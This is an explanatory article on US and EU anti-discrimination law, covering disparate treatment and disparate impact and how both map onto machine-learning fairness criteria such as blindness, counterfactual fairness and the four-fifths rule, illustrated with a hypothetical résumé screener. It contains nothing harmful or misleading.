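# Disparate treatment and disparate impact in learned models and their representations

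## The two legal ideas of discrimination and how they reached machine learning

Disparate treatment and disparate impact are the two main forms of unlawful discrimination in United States civil rights law. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral, such as a written test, but harms one group more than another and lacks an adequate justification. Congress and the courts developed both ideas with human decision makers in mind. Computer scientists later applied the terms to statistical models that help decide whom to hire, lend to or jail, and the meanings changed. A lawyer and an engineer may now mean different things when they say that a hiring model has a disparate impact.

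### Disparate treatment

The central statute on employment discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a federal agency, enforces it. Under Title VII, an employer may not dismiss, refuse to hire or otherwise discriminate against any individual "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Separate statutes cover age and disability. Most of the law of disparate treatment concerns what the words "because of" require.

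The simplest violation is open classification, a rule that names the protected attribute, such as "no women may apply". Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, point out that the employer's business reasons make no difference. If an employer has sound statistics showing that women leave the workforce more often than men, penalizing female applicants on that basis is still disparate treatment, even if the employer bears women no ill will and the prediction is right on average. This matters for machine learning because a predictive model will use any accurate group average in its data unless its designers prevent it. Title VII has a narrow exception where religion, sex or national origin is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning a real requirement of the job, but it has no such exception for race.

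An employer can also commit disparate treatment with a rule that never mentions the protected attribute. For example, a company does so if it adopts a written test in order to keep Hispanic applicants out, even if every applicant takes the same test. For claims under the Constitution, the Supreme Court asks, in Kleinberg and colleagues' paraphrase, whether officials chose the practice because of its adverse effects on a group rather than in spite of them. Under this standard, officials do not intend a harm that they foresee but accept in pursuit of another goal.

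Few employers admit to a discriminatory motive, so courts let plaintiffs prove it indirectly. The usual procedure comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a 1973 Supreme Court case. A rejected applicant must first show that they belong to a protected group, that they were qualified, that they were rejected, and that the job stayed open afterwards. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for the rejection. The applicant can still win by showing that this reason is a pretext, for instance because the employer has given different reasons at different times.

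Plaintiffs in such cases rely heavily on comparisons between people. A Stanford AI Lab blog post explaining these procedures to machine learning researchers gives the example of a company whose rules require it to dismiss anyone it accuses of stealing its property. The company dismisses a Black employee under the rule but only suspends white employees whom it accuses of the same offense. Because the employees are "similarly situated", race becomes the likely explanation unless the company can supply another. Statistics about the workforce can support a claim, but they do not normally prove an individual case by themselves. Under a 1991 amendment, the plaintiff has to show only that race or sex was "a motivating factor" in the decision, even if there were other reasons for it.

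### Griggs v. Duke Power and disparate impact

Nothing described so far would help someone excluded by a pointless requirement that an employer adopted in good faith. That was the situation in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1971.

Duke Power's generating station at Draper, North Carolina, had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. When it ended that policy, it began to require a high school diploma for transfers out of Labor, as it had for most other good jobs since 1955. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began to require new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests. A few months later it let existing employees without a diploma transfer if they passed the Wonderlic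 test of general intelligence and the Bennett test of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

These requirements disadvantaged Black candidates far more than white candidates. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white candidates passed a set of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett, against 6% of Black candidates. Neither figure describes the applicants at Draper, but the Court relied on both, along with a lower court's finding that white candidates did far better on the company's requirements. It attributed the gap to the inferior education that Black people had received in segregated schools. The company had not caused that inequality, but its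 requirements allowed the effects to extend to employment at the plant.

The court of appeals had ruled for Duke Power because it found no discriminatory purpose behind the diploma and test requirements. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress had aimed the Act at the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation, and that it therefore covered practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The standard was business necessity, which meant that an employer could not keep a requirement that excluded Black workers unless it could show that the requirement was related to job performance. Duke Power could not show this and had never seriously studied the question. A vice president testified only that the company thought the requirements would generally improve the workforce. White employees who had joined before the diploma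 rule were still doing their jobs well and earning promotions without a diploma. The company had offered to pay two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The Court took this as a sign of good intent but held that good intent did not make the requirements lawful.

*Griggs* did not make unequal results unlawful in themselves. The Court stated explicitly that Title VII does not guarantee anyone a job and that employers may use tests, provided the tests "measure the person for the job, and not the person in the abstract".

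Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991, as the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995) show. A disparate impact case now has three steps.

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group. If the parts of the employer's decision process are not capable of separation for analysis, the plaintiff may challenge the whole process as one practice.
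2. The employer must then justify the practice, by showing that it relates to the particular job and is "consistent with business necessity".
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can win by pointing to an alternative practice that would do less harm and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Two other provisions of the same year are relevant to models. Employers cannot use business necessity as a defense to a claim of intentional discrimination, so an employer who openly uses race cannot justify it by arguing that race predicts performance. Title VII also now forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to set different pass marks, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who notices that a test excludes too many Black applicants can drop the test or look for a better one, but cannot lower the pass mark only for Black applicants.

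### The Constitution, and European law

The duty to justify unequal effects comes from statutes. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court established that the Constitution imposes no such duty on the government. The police department of Washington, D.C., gave applicants a written test of verbal ability, Test 21, and four times as many Black as white applicants failed it. The court of appeals applied the Title VII approach and found a constitutional violation. The Supreme Court rejected that standard, holding that an official act is not unconstitutional "solely because it has a racially disproportionate impact". Unequal effects still carry some weight as evidence. Open Casebook, an online collection of law teaching materials, highlights the Court's remark that judges may often infer a discriminatory purpose from all the relevant facts, including the fact that a law bears more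 heavily on one race.

Critics of a public body's hiring test can therefore challenge it under both the Constitution and Title VII, and get different results. For the same reason, Congress could repeal disparate impact liability. Some lawyers argue that the liability is itself unlawful.

People defend the disparate impact doctrine for two different reasons, which Kleinberg and colleagues set out. The first is that disparate impact helps detect hidden motives. If an employer has no good reason for a rule that happens to exclude women, a bad reason becomes more plausible. The second is that, whatever the motive, society should not let neutral-looking practices keep traditionally subordinated groups in that position. Only the second reason naturally explains why a model that nobody designed to discriminate is a concern.

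European Union law makes nearly the same distinction. Direct discrimination, which corresponds to disparate treatment, occurs when someone treats a person less favorably than another in a comparable situation on a protected ground. Indirect discrimination, which corresponds to disparate impact, occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts members of a group at a particular disadvantage and is not an appropriate and necessary means of achieving a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination is a little wider than disparate treatment because a European claimant can establish it without proving any intention to discriminate.

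### A résumé screener

Suppose a company receives far more applications than its staff can read, and buys software to choose whom to interview. The software is a learned classifier, which is a rule for sorting cases into categories (here "interview" and "reject") that is computed from past examples instead of written by a programmer. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend distinguishing two algorithms: the "trainer", which produces the rule from past examples, and the "screener", which is the rule itself and scores each new applicant. Most of the employer's choices go into the trainer, although applicants are subject only to the screener.

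Each past example consists of features and a training label. The features are the applicant's recorded properties, such as degrees, previous jobs and the wording of the résumé. The training label is the outcome the screener should learn to predict, such as whether the company hired the person or how a manager later rated their work. The trainer searches for a rule whose predictions from the features match the labels as often as possible.

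Older screeners worked from a short list of features chosen by hand. A modern one usually begins by using a neural network *g* to turn the whole résumé *x* into a representation, or embedding, *Z* = *g*(*x*). *Z* is a vector, an ordered list of typically several hundred numbers. A scoring rule then multiplies each number in *Z* by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The company interviews everyone who scores above some threshold, say 0.7.

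The network *g* often comes from a different company, which trained it on a huge body of general text for no particular purpose. Its users can attach other scoring rules to the same vector, for example to predict salaries or to match people with advertisements. Each of these uses is called a downstream task. The vector as a whole may carry information about years of experience and sex, even if no single number in it stands for either. Title VII regulates things that employers do, such as hiring, dismissing and classifying people, whereas a vector has no effect on an applicant until someone attaches a scoring rule and a threshold to it.

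This makes the legal significance of a biased representation hard to determine. The Stanford AI Lab post suggests that if a company knows that a pretrained language model such as BERT represents some groups in stereotyped ways, and builds its hiring model on BERT without safeguards, the stereotypes could serve as direct evidence of motive. That inference seems hasty. Failing to correct a known problem can count against an employer, but an employer can know of a harm without having chosen the tool because of it.

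Most developers do not give a screener the applicant's race. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, connects this practice with American equality law's commitment to formal colorblindness. Leaving race out does not remove the information, because other features serve as proxies, meaning that they carry information about the protected attribute, as a postcode or a first name can. Deleting the name and sex from a résumé still leaves the women's college, the year of graduation and the captaincy of the women's rugby team. Many weak proxies together can reveal what no single one does, and a representation built from every word on the page is well suited to combining them.

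The difficulty is that some proxies are also good predictors of job performance. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, calls this problem "redundant encodings" and sees no obvious way to decide how strongly a feature must correlate with a protected attribute before it becomes worrying, or how relevant it must be to the decision before an employer may use it anyway.

### How the distinction reached machine learning

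Computer scientists had been publishing on discrimination in data mining for some years when Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, gave the subject its best-known legal treatment. Barocas, a technology policy researcher at Princeton, and Selbst, a lawyer and former circuit designer, explain how a model can discriminate without anyone intending it, and how such cases would fare under Title VII. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, had already presented the argument to the EEOC. The argument follows the construction of a model from the beginning, and it fits the résumé screener well.

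Whoever builds a hiring screener must first define a "good" employee in terms a computer can measure. Sales, length of service and managers' ratings are all defensible choices, and each may favor different groups. If the company has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a screener that uses its past decisions as labels will learn to reject them too, because training treats those decisions as correct. The sample may also be lopsided. If only a few of a firm's best performers are older, and their backgrounds differ from those of the younger majority, the screener will mostly learn what successful young employees look like.

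The available features may also be too coarse. Employers may learn little about an applicant's job skills from the reputation of their university, but that information is free, and better information costs money. Members of some protected groups graduate from prestigious universities at lower rates, so employers who rely on reputation will overlook a larger share of the capable applicants from those groups.

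Proxies cause problems even when nothing else is wrong with a model. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company that built tools to predict which employees would quit. One of its best predictors was the distance between home and work. Because American cities are racially segregated, that distance can also be a good indicator of race, so Evolv left it out, though other companies used it.

An employer could also use a model to discriminate on purpose, by searching for obscure features that identify a disfavored group. Barocas and Selbst worried less about this, because intentional discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer has little need to disguise it this way. They therefore concentrated on disparate impact and concluded that an accurate model that relies on proxies is difficult to challenge, because its accuracy is evidence that it is job related. An inaccurate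 model should be easier to challenge, since the employer could adopt a corrected version as the less harmful alternative. But if the labels are biased, the model will appear to work well under the usual check, which compares its predictions with those same labels.

Barocas also organized a series of workshops with computer scientists on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. Researchers there wanted criteria they could compute, and the two legal categories were an obvious starting point. The versions they adopted were much simpler than the legal concepts. According to *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017), "disparate treatment" had come to refer in the technical literature to whether a classifier is blind to the protected attribute, and "disparate impact" to whether every group receives positive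 decisions at the same rate. Later work added other statistical criteria.

Lipton and colleagues proposed separate names for the technical properties, and using them avoids a lot of confusion. A model has treatment disparity if its output depends on the protected attribute, and impact disparity if its outcomes differ between groups. A model can have either or both whether or not anyone has broken the law.

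| Term | What someone must show | Whether a good reason excuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (legal) | The employer acted because of a protected attribute | Rarely; business necessity is no defense |
| Treatment disparity (technical) | The model's output depends on the protected attribute | Reasons play no part in the definition |
| Disparate impact (legal) | A particular practice harms one group more | Yes, if the practice is job related and necessary, and the employer has not refused a less harmful one |
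| Impact disparity (technical) | Outcomes differ between groups | Reasons play no part in the definition |

The résumé screener can have either technical property without the corresponding legal wrong. If a hospital's screener rejects everyone without a nursing license, and one group holds fewer licenses than another, the result is an impact disparity but very probably not a violation, because the work requires the license. The legal wrong can also occur without the technical property. An employer who wants to avoid hiring women might instruct the trainer to penalize women's colleges. The screener never receives the applicant's sex as an input, so it shows no treatment disparity on the narrowest technical reading, but it is plainly disparate treatment in law. Lipton and colleagues mention the historical equivalent, the literacy tests that officials once used to decide who could vote.

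The legal status of treatment disparity is harder to settle when its purpose is to correct a bias. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a college whose applicants submit letters from high school teachers, some of whom write weaker letters for students of one race. Only a model with access to race can learn that these students go on to earn better grades than their letters suggest and raise its predictions for them. Such a model shows treatment disparity, and Kleinberg and colleagues consider the law on it not entirely clear. An employer who tried the same correction on hiring test scores would also have to consider the 1991 ban on adjusting scores by race.

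## What counts as disparate treatment by a model

A court can try to discover a manager's reasons for rejecting an applicant, but a résumé-screening model may reject applicants whom nobody at the company ever considered, so the court needs something else to examine. Researchers and lawyers have used three tests. For blindness, they examine the model's inputs; for the causal test, the decision the same person would have received with a different race or sex; and for intent, the purposes of the people who built the model. These tests often give different results for the same model.

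### Blindness

Let *s* be an applicant's value of the protected attribute *S*, *x* the applicant's other features, and *f* the model. The model is blind if

*f*(*x*, *s*) = *f*(*x*, *s*′) for every *x* and every pair of values *s* and *s*′.

In other words, changing only the entry for race or sex never changes the score. A model that does not receive the attribute meets this condition automatically. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls the same idea "fairness through unawareness".

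Blindness appeals to regulators because an auditor can check it just by reading the list of inputs. In 2019 the U.S. housing department proposed to shield housing algorithms from disparate impact claims if they left out protected attributes and close proxies. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, object that leaving out these variables does not show that there is no causal connection.

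A blind model can even create a racial difference that the outcome itself does not have. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive driving, *U*, causes accidents, *Y*, and also makes people prefer red cars, *X*. Members of one race buy more red cars for reasons unrelated to how they drive, and they have no more accidents than anyone else. In the simplest version,

*X* = α*S* + β*U* and *Y* = γ*U*.

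The insurer cannot observe *U*. If it predicts accidents from the color of the car alone, linear regression gives the prediction λ*X*, where λ = βγ·Var(*U*) / (α²·Var(*S*) + β²·Var(*U*)). Substituting the equation for *X* gives λα*S* + λβ*U*, and the first term is a surcharge for race. If the insurer also uses race, regression gives (γ/β)*X* − (αγ/β)*S*, which simplifies to γ*U*. The second model uses race only to subtract the part of the color preference that race explains, so customers pay only for their driving.

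This cancellation depends on the equations. In another of their examples, a city predicts arrests from where people live, and heavier policing in some neighborhoods produces more arrests. Adding race to the regression in that case does not remove the influence of race.

### Counterfactual fairness and direct effects

The insurance example suggests a test based on causes. Kusner and colleagues start from a causal model, which is a set of equations stating how each variable depends on others and on unobserved background factors *U*. Let Ŷ(*S*←*s*′) be the prediction a person would receive if *S* had been *s*′ and their background factors had stayed the same. A predictor is counterfactually fair if

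P( Ŷ(*S*←*s*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *S* = *s* ) = P( Ŷ(*S*←*s*′) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *S* = *s* )

for every prediction *y*, every *x* and *s*, and every other possible value *s*′. Both sides describe the same applicant, with actual features *x* and actual attribute *s*. Only the world in which the model scores them differs.

Suppose a woman applies through the résumé screener. The calculation has three steps.

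1. Use her résumé and her sex to infer the background factors, such as ability, that would explain them.
2. Set her sex to male in the causal model.
3. Run the equations forward with the same background factors, to obtain the résumé she would have had as a man, and score that.

This is much stricter than blindness because the résumé changes along with the attribute. The simplest way to satisfy it is to use only features that the protected attribute does not affect, even indirectly, but there may be no such features. Kusner and colleagues tried to predict first-year grades for 21,790 law students and decided that race and sex influenced every available score. They therefore built one predictor from an estimate of each student's underlying knowledge and another from the part of each score that race and sex could not explain. These two fair predictors were slightly less accurate, with typical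 errors of 0.929 and 0.918, compared with 0.894 for a blind model and 0.873 for a model using all features. When they simulated the same students with a different race, the blind model's predictions shifted. Changing sex made almost no difference, because sex hardly affected the scores in these data.

The simulation was based on an assumed causal model, so its results cannot show that the model is correct. Kusner and colleagues accept that the equations in such a model are generally impossible to falsify, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data.

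Counterfactual fairness also makes the decision maker answerable for everything that race or sex has done to a person's life. A weaker demand is that the attribute should have no direct effect on the decision. The standard illustration is admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women had a lower overall success rate because they applied to more competitive courses. Someone who regards the choice of course as the applicant's own will accept that difference and object only to an effect of sex that remains once the course is fixed. To express this, one sorts the causal routes from *S* to the decision into acceptable and unfair ones, and holds the features *K* that lie only on acceptable routes at their actual values *k*:

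P( Ŷ(*S*←*s*, *K*←*k*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *S* = *s* ) = P( Ŷ(*S*←*s*′, *K*←*k*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *S* = *s* ).

If every feature counts as acceptable, the whole résumé stays fixed and the condition reduces to blindness. Lam (2024), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, draws blindness as a causal graph with no arrow from the attribute to the decision. If no feature counts as acceptable, the condition is full counterfactual fairness. Most of the disagreement is therefore about which routes are unfair, and data cannot settle that.

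At its strictest, the causal test begins to resemble a test of impact. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that every counterfactually fair algorithm selects all groups at the same rate, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with equal rates counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence. Kusner and colleagues had already proved a limited version of it, for cases where the features and the attribute exactly determine the relevant background factors. Even the limited version makes counterfactual fairness a poor translation of disparate treatment, since an employer can select groups at different rates without treating anyone worse because of race.

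### Whether race can change while all else stays fixed

Causal tests assume that it makes sense to speak of the same applicant with a different race. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu reject that assumption, Kohler-Hausmann in a 2019 article on the dangers of counterfactual thinking about racial discrimination. On their view, race is a social category, and a person's neighborhood, schooling and name are part of what makes them a member of it, rather than separate facts that race influences. If the analyst switches race but holds these fixed, only the label on the file changes, and if the analyst lets them change too, it is unclear what still makes this the same applicant.

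Other versions of the worry are more practical. The Stanford AI Lab post points out that race and sex come before nearly everything else in a person's life, so an analyst who controls for later events removes part of the effect they want to measure. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that before applying the formula someone must choose which alternative worlds to consider and what the person would be like in them. Harned and Wallach, in *Stretching Human Laws to Apply to Machines*, find a related problem in the usual courtroom comparison between similarly situated people. Almost no two applicants differ only in race. If two did, their files would contain no proxies to tell them apart, and a blind model would have to give them the same score, so the comparison can never expose discrimination by a blind model.

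Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for a bundle of narrower changes, each of which may be possible alone even if all of them together are not. Experimenters who put randomly chosen names on job applications change one of these, the employer's perception of race. Kusner and colleagues add that people can call racial unfairness real only because plausible causal chains link race to outcomes. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) reports another argument from defenders, that an auditor who uses counterfactuals must state which cause they mean, whether a crude recorded category or a large social structure. Courts also routinely compare claimants with hypothetical people.

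The reply about names works for the narrow question of whether a résumé's score changes when a tester changes only the name. Answering that question requires no theory of what race is. Auditors of language models use this method, and Kleinberg and colleagues count the ability to rerun a decision with one feature changed as an advantage of algorithms over managers. The reply is much less useful for full counterfactual fairness, which requires the entire résumé that the applicant would have had if their race had been different. Kohler-Hausmann and Hu's objection to that broader approach still seems strong.

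### Intent, and whether a model can have it

The constitutional test of intent comes from the 1979 Supreme Court case *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*. The test is whether a legislature adopted a law "because of", and not merely "in spite of", the harm it would do to a group. Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs. Although 97.7% of veterans were men at the time, the Court would not treat the preference as sex discrimination unless the legislature had meant to disadvantage women.

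In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) points out that on this approach machine learning would involve almost no proxy discrimination. Developers rarely instruct a program to exclude a group, and a learning system "is not motivated at all" but finds whatever features predict the target outcome. Xiang and Raji regard intent as inherently human and doubt whether disparate treatment is a relevant concept for the non-human parts of a system.

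Harned and Wallach argue that an employer can discriminate intentionally without ill will, so a machine's lack of hatred does not rule out disparate treatment. They add that a manager may hide a reliance on race, but anyone who can inspect a model with race among its features can see that reliance. They are right about liability, but the employer, not the model, intended to classify by race when it included race as a feature.

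Only the people who make and use a scoring model can have intent, and Kleinberg and colleagues would direct legal scrutiny at the choices made in building it. A case study also titled *Counterfactual fairness* describes a court similarly scrutinizing how a food delivery platform ranked its riders. The platform took care not to deduct points when a rider had an accident at work or when its own system failed, but it made no such allowance for some other causes of absence. The court concluded that ignoring those causes was a deliberate design choice, not a technical limitation. Under *Feeney*, a plaintiff would have to show more than a deliberate choice, because a company can choose to ignore the reasons for an absence without wanting to harm the people who have them.

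A language model can write out a reason for rejecting someone. A court can read that explanation, but the stated reason may not be what produced the rejection.

Models often discriminate without anyone wanting them to. A screening model may learn from old decisions to mark down women even though everyone involved hoped it would not. Whether this can still be treatment "because of" sex depends on what the phrase means. If it requires only that sex caused the treatment, no one has to intend anything, and Xiang and Raji observe that causality motivates most discrimination statutes. If it requires a purpose, the learned penalty does not qualify. *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Campbell and Smith, 2022) takes an intermediate position, on which direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person adversely and regards the protected characteristic as a factor in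 favor of doing so. This does not require hostility, but it does require someone who can regard something as a reason, which a scoring rule probably cannot do.

The law does not always require a conscious reason, even when a person makes the decision. According to Kelly-Lyth's *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (2023), a worker has a claim for direct discrimination under British law if a manager's implicit bias affected the outcome, though the EU's Court of Justice has been less explicit.

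### Proxies as direct discrimination in European law

Direct discrimination does not require intent under European law, so a model can discriminate directly even if its makers mean well. Most lawyers have treated algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination, but Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* that this is a legal mistake and that some biases in widely used algorithms may be direct discrimination. The classification matters because an employer can justify indirect discrimination but hardly ever direct discrimination. Accuracy is not a defense either. In *Test-Achats*, the Court of Justice rejected insurance premiums based on sex even though sex helps to predict claims.

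Weerts and colleagues develop what they consider the clearest basis for claiming that an algorithm directly discriminates. The Court of Justice treats a decision as directly discriminatory if it rests on a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. In *Dekker*, it held that a decision based on pregnancy was a decision based on sex. Weerts and colleagues divide the claim against an algorithm into two parts. Proxy capacity means that the model contains a criterion with such a link, and proxy use means that the criterion significantly influenced a worse outcome for the claimant. Many models contain features that could reveal a person's sex or ethnicity but do not use them for that purpose.

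Courts have not settled how close the link must be. British courts require everyone whom the criterion disadvantages to have the characteristic, although it need not disadvantage everyone who has it. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. This disadvantaged only men aged 60 to 64, who had to pay when women of the same age did not, so it was direct discrimination against men. The Court of Justice has been less strict. In *WABE* it held that an employer's ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs was not direct discrimination, but that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be, because some religions require such signs. Some people wear large political signs too, so such a ban would not affect only people of those religions. But in *Jyske Finans* the Court refused to infer a person's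 ethnic origin from their country of birth.

Judges often ask whether the claimant would have fared better "but for" the characteristic, which resembles a counterfactual test, but they do not apply it mechanically. In the British case *B v A*, a manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that this would not have happened but for her sex. The tribunal found that the reason was the breakdown of the relationship and that her sex was only part of the background. So although European law does not require an intention to discriminate, it requires more than a causal chain that begins with sex.

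Machine learning makes inextricable links harder to find, because they may exist only in combinations of features. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that later admitted girls. Attendance identifies a former pupil as a man only when combined with an age above a certain limit.

Even a single feature can have a weak overall association with a protected attribute while some of its values identify that attribute almost perfectly. Weerts and colleagues examined a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 U.S. census using mutual information, a measure of association that runs from 0 for independent variables to 1 for interchangeable ones. The feature most strongly associated with sex was relationship to the householder, which scored only 0.271. Yet two of its values, "husband" and "wife", identified sex almost perfectly. The overall score was low because the other values were less informative.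 They also found that everyone born in Laos belonged to a single racial category, but there were only 23 such people, and after *Jyske Finans* a court would probably not accept country of birth as an inextricable link.

*Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment* concludes that the doctrine could apply to proxies in hiring systems if people can detect and understand them. This condition seriously limits the doctrine's use against a screener built on a representation, because the weak proxies the screener combines may never form a criterion that a claimant could name. The article suggests that a claimant might still win by showing that the protected characteristic determined the decision.

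### Four screeners

The table applies the tests to four versions of the résumé screener. The no-direct-effect test gives the same answers as blindness if all other features stay fixed, and its answers get closer to those of counterfactual fairness as more causal paths count as unfair.

| Screener | Blindness | Counterfactual fairness | Intent to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer deletes race but keeps the postcode | Satisfied | Violated if race affects where people live and this changes their scores | Absent, unless someone kept the postcode for that purpose |
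| The model infers sex from a first name | Satisfied, if recorded sex is not an input | Violated if the inferred sex changes the score | Absent if the inference arose in training; otherwise depends on why someone added it |
| The developer picks a feature because it screens out a group | Satisfied, if the group itself is not an input | Usually violated, but not always | Present |
| The model uses race to help a disadvantaged group | Violated | Can be satisfied | No wish to exclude the group it helps; others may still lose places |

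Whether the postcode is a proxy for race depends on the theory of proxies. Hellman contrasts it with membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease, which a life insurer might use to predict claims. On a statistical theory, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. Group membership is a proxy by this definition, but the postcode is not, because it also reflects income and wealth and would help predict loan repayment even among people of one race. On a historical theory, a feature is a proxy if past injustice explains the correlation, so the postcode is a proxy and group membership is not. Hellman concludes that the meaning of "proxy" cannot settle the matter, because calling a feature a proxy, in the sense that matters, means holding that courts should treat it like the protected attribute. That judgment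 requires a view about what discrimination is and why the law protects the attribute.

American courts would normally treat the use of postcodes as a question of disparate impact if there was no racial purpose behind it. Harned and Wallach think an employer who rejected everyone from postcodes with a median income below the poverty line might also be liable for disparate treatment, and that the plaintiff could easily show pretext. Pretext seems harder to show than they suggest, because it requires a concealed reason, and an employer who adopted the rule out of foolishness may not have one.

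The first name shows how little blindness can mean. If a company's software guesses each applicant's sex and then scores men higher, it does in two steps what an openly sexist rule does in one. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* gives a condition that would catch this. For a proxy *P*, here the name, it requires

P( Ŷ | do(*P* = *p*) ) = P( Ŷ | do(*P* = *p*′) ) for all *p* and *p*′,

where "do" means setting the name to a chosen value instead of observing it. The condition covers only the proxies someone thought to test. A network may also reconstruct sex from the rest of the résumé, and whether it then relies on what it has reconstructed is a further question.

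A developer who picks a feature in order to exclude a group commits disparate treatment, but the causal test can fail to detect it. In an example adapted from Weerts and colleagues, education tends to weaken religious belief and widen vocabulary. A developer who wants fewer religious employees makes the screener reward a wide vocabulary. Religion does not cause vocabulary here, so changing an applicant's religion would not change their vocabulary or score. The screener is therefore counterfactually fair, even though the developer designed it to discriminate.

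Using race to help a disadvantaged group produces the reverse conflict. Like the insurer's use of race to price red cars correctly, it may satisfy counterfactual fairness because the model takes race into account, but this carries little legal weight. Harned and Wallach note that deliberate racial classification attracts the strictest judicial scrutiny whether the motive is hostile or benign, and that Title VII protects people of every race. Xiang (2022) warns that courts could end up permitting biased algorithms and condemning efforts to correct them.

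Replacing race with a neutral feature may not avoid disparate treatment. Hellman quotes guidance that Attorney General Pam Bondi issued in July 2025 for recipients of federal funds. It treats neutral criteria that function as proxies, such as geographic targeting, as unlawful if someone designs or applies them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" by protected characteristics. On that view, a blind screener would be unlawful if its makers added postcodes to interview more Black applicants. Hellman considers existing law unclear on whether such an intention is enough to turn a neutral feature into a proxy.

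## What counts as disparate impact in a model

A screener that cannot see group membership can still select far fewer applicants from one group than from another for interviews. Engineers did not settle on a single measure of this kind of harm. Technical papers use "disparate impact", or a close variant, to mean unequal selection rates, unequal error rates, or worse model performance for one group. These measures can give different results for the same model, even about which group is worse off.

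### One screener and two groups

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply through the résumé screener. In group A, 60 could do the job well, and in group B, 30 could, so the groups' base rates are 60% and 30%. In both groups, the screener selects 80% of the qualified applicants (the true positive rate) and 10% of the unqualified ones (the false positive rate).

| | Group A | Group B |
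|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 48 | 24 |
| Unqualified and selected | 4 | 7 |
| Selection rate | 52% | 31% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy (correct decisions) | 84% | 87% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 92% | 77% |

In the formulas below, *S* is the applicant's group, *Y* is 1 if the applicant is qualified and 0 if not, and Ŷ is 1 if the screener selects them.

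### Selection rates

Demographic parity requires every group to receive positive decisions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | *S* = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | *S* = B).

The screener fails, with rates of 52% and 31%. In a survey of fairness measures, Pessach and Shmueli (2020) call the difference between the two rates "demographic parity" and their ratio "disparate impact". The choice of measure matters most when few people succeed. Rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one percentage point, but the second is half the first.

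The ratio entered computer science through Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. On their definition, a dataset has disparate impact if

P(Ŷ = 1 | *S* = B) / P(Ŷ = 1 | *S* = A) ≤ 0.8,

where A is the majority group. The worked example gives 31/52, or 0.60. The threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under that rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

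Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the Supreme Court has resisted a "rigid mathematical formula", that an employer can justify an unequal effect, and that their definition ignores statistical significance. Many later users kept the formula without these caveats. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) trace how a statement about what certain agencies would usually accept as evidence in employment cases became a definition of disparate impact for any decision about people.

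The Guidelines compare each group with whichever group has the highest rate, whereas the formula compares it with the majority. If the majority does worse, the ratio exceeds 1 and always passes. Some software avoids this by accepting only ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. Watkins and colleagues also point out that the result depends on which outcome one counts. If a lender approves 95% of one group and 80% of another, the approval ratio is 0.84, which passes. But the lender refuses 5% of the first group and 20% of the second, so members of the second are four times as likely to be refused.

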